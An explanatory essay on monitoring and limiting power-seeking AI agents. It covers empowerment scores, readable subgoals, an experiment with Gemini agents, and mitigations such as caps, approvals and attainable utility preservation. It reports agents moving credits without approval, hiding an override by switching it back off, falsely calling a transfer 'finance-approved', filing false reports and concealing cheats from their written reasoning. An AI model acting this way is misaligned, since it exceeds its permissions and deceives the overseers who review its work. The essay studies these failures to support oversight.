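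Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps that gain it access, 20 of which the task doesn't need. If the score flags 90% of such steps whether or not the task needs them, it will flag 882 necessary steps and 18 surplus ones. Only 2% of the flagged steps will be surplus, and the reviewer will still have to find out what the task needed. The score would be more useful for narrowing down a long record in which most steps gain no access.

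The score also rises with competence, which makes agents hard to compare. In an airline customer-service test, models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, and their performance rose in the same order. The largest model scored highest because it was better at the job, so an overseer who treated a high score as a warning would have investigated the best performer first.

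A high empowerment score may be more informative when the agent performs poorly. On the discussion forum, Qwen2.5-32B did badly at its tasks but had about as much empowerment as two better models. In 43 of its 106 runs, it had left the test site for the real internet, usually Reddit, which an overseer would want to know. But in a retail customer-service test, the smaller models had higher empowerment because they made up invalid commands that returned a variety of error messages. High empowerment with poor results can therefore mean that an agent has left its boundaries, or just that it is confused.

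Unused control is even harder to detect. If an agent obtains a password and then does the same thing every time, its actions carry no information about its future, so its effective empowerment is zero from then on. The 20 spare hours that an agent rents and never uses would also have little effect on the score. The older definition would count both the password and the hours because it covers what the agent could do, but it is much harder to compute.

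A simpler approach would be to ask an LLM how much control each state gives. Song and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and report that its ratings were 10 to 25 times too high. However, they asked it for a score between 0 and 10 and compared that score with values in bits, so the size of the gap may not be meaningful.

### What a written plan leaves out

Overseers could also read the subgoals. Researchers often present this as an advantage of hierarchical agents, and Director's pictures of wood and caves show something about its manager's aims. An LLM's subgoals are even easier to read because they are already in English.

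But a subgoal specifies a result and usually leaves out how the agent will get there. "Find 500 more credits" could mean asking the finance department for them or taking them from another team. The subgoal also doesn't specify what the agent should leave alone, such as the eggs a cook mustn't break on the way to the flour. It may even leave out what the agent gains, as HIRO's subgoals left out the bridge.

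An agent's account of its work can also be false, as some of the final reports in the office jobs were. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the account with the commands the agent ran and the state of the files afterwards.

Training an agent to write more acceptable plans could make them less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the pressure against cheating also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Similarly, if an overseer penalises the words "get the administrator's password", the agent might still get the password but leave that step out of its written plan.

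### An approved way to give up

Changing the task may do more than watching the agent. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a follow-up with the two Gemini models that had taken the most shortcuts, on the three office jobs that had produced the most. In every run the official route didn't work. They tried three changes, one at a time:

- a general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules;
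- a rule for the particular job, stated in the prompt itself;
- a tool for reporting an obstacle, which counted as finishing the job if the agent had tried the official route first.

Each model did each job three times under each condition. The table gives the number of runs in which it took the shortcut.

| Change | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 13 of 18 |
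| General reminder | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 18 |
| Rule stated in the prompt | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 18 |
| Approved way to report an obstacle | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 4 of 18 |

The changes may not be equally effective despite their equal totals, since 4 out of 18 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 45%. The evidence for a reduction is stronger, because the totals fell under all three changes and the researchers repeated the unchanged condition for comparison. But they chose the models and jobs with the most shortcuts, so there would be fewer to prevent elsewhere.

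The approved report gave 14 of the 18 runs an acceptable ending, with a record of what had gone wrong. With the reminder or the rule, most agents that avoided the shortcut left the job unfinished. A company that measures its agents by how many jobs they finish would count those runs as failures, and might then train or select agents that take the shortcut. That is less likely if the company counts an honest report as finishing the job.

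Agents may report obstacles too readily, because writing a report is easier than doing the work. The tool partly guards against this by requiring agents to try the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested the tool only where that route was blocked, so we don't know how often an agent would give up on a job it could have finished.

Twelve shortcuts remained despite these changes, nine of them in the job with the cloud budget. The agents that took the shortcut in that job never used the reporting tool, even when they had it. They moved the credits and then recorded the problem as solved. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a transfer to respect the rule, then decided that the other team's credits were an internal resource and moved them again.

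The other three came from the software rollout. Gemini 3 Flash switched on the maintenance override, finished the rollout and switched the override off again, so anyone checking the settings afterwards would have found nothing wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed a report in one run, but only after using the override and finishing. Reports therefore have to come before the forbidden step to be of much use, and the log has to record changes as they happen.

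### Caps, stopping points and approval

The agents could take the last few shortcuts because the tools didn't block them. The documents and the prompt said that the finance department had to approve any transfer of another team's credits, but the transfer tool didn't enforce this rule. If it had, the agents couldn't have taken that shortcut, however they interpreted the rule. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't test such a change, so this conclusion rests on how the tool works.

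A cap on resources is the simplest limit of this kind. In the climate simulation, a cap of 100 hours would stop the agent from renting 130, but it would still let the agent hold 20 idle hours when it needs only 80. A cap of 88 hours would leave a reserve of 10% and reduce the possible surplus to eight hours. But if the simulation needed 95 hours, the agent could not finish within the cap.

LLM agents took the most shortcuts when their routes were blocked. Tighter caps block more routes, so they could make some agents look harder for a way around the caps. It seems wise to combine a cap with a quick way to ask for more, and to make sure the agent can't change the cap.

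Stopping points limit how long an agent can keep gathering resources for a subgoal, as in the battery example. For an LLM agent, it would help if something other than the agent decided when the subgoal was complete. If the subgoal is to get 500 credits, a short program could check the balance, return control when it reaches 500, and withdraw any access the agent had received just for that step.

The available evidence is more about how much interruptions hinder agents than about how they affect control. Constant interruption hindered Liu and Jing's agents only slightly, but it would probably hinder an LLM agent more, since the agent would have to explain or reread its situation each time. Checking the agent when it gains access or money would hinder it less than checking it at every step.

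Requiring approval for new access puts a person at those points. This works best when routine access is already on an approved list, so that people see only the unusual requests. If they have to approve hundreds of harmless logins to find one that matters, they will probably stop reading them carefully. The approval also has to come from outside the agent. A system that accepted the agent's own note would have let through the transfer that one agent falsely called "finance-approved".

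### Charging an agent for gaining power

Caps and approvals require somebody to know in advance which resources matter. Another idea is to make control itself costly. Alexander Turner, who proved the theorems on power-seeking with several colleagues, set out a method for this in a 2022 doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. The method is called attainable utility preservation. It gives the agent some extra goals that have nothing to do with its task and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them. In simplified form, the new reward is

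$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \bigr| .$$

$r(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at extra goal $i$ after that action. $\varnothing$ is doing nothing, $n$ is the number of extra goals, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An administrator's password would help with many of the extra goals, so the agent would get a large penalty for taking it. The formula also penalises losing abilities, because Turner wanted to limit side effects in general. A version that penalised only gains in power would count only the increases.

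The method doesn't need a list of dangerous resources, but it can't account for whether the task needs a step or whether the agent has permission to take it. The agent will take any step whose benefit is larger than the penalty for its effect on the extra goals.

| Step | Benefit to the task | Average gain in what the agent could achieve | Penalty strength $\lambda$ that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
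| Log in to the account the task requires | 10 | 4 | above 2.5 |
| Log in to a second account to save some time | 1 | 4 | above 0.25 |
| Keep a copy of a minor password to save some time | 1 | 0.2 | above 5 |

With $\lambda$ at 1, the agent logs in to the account it needs, leaves the second account alone and keeps the minor password. To stop it from keeping the password, the designer would have to raise $\lambda$ above 5, and then the agent wouldn't log in at all. The penalty is good at preventing large gains in control that bring little benefit, but it is much worse at preventing small gains the task doesn't require, and it can prevent useful work that needs a lot of access.

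Turner tested the method in small grids and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. In the larger environments, one randomly generated extra goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects, with a modest drop in its task performance. These experiments measured damage to the surroundings, so they don't show how the penalty would affect an agent that collects passwords or credits.

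Applying it to an LLM agent would require an estimate of how much each step changes what the agent can do. Song and colleagues' method could provide this estimate, but its scores rise with competence, so training could lower them by making the agent worse at its job, much as taking away written reasoning did in the grid. If the penalty covered only what the agent could do by itself, it could also pass a password to a second agent without changing its own score.
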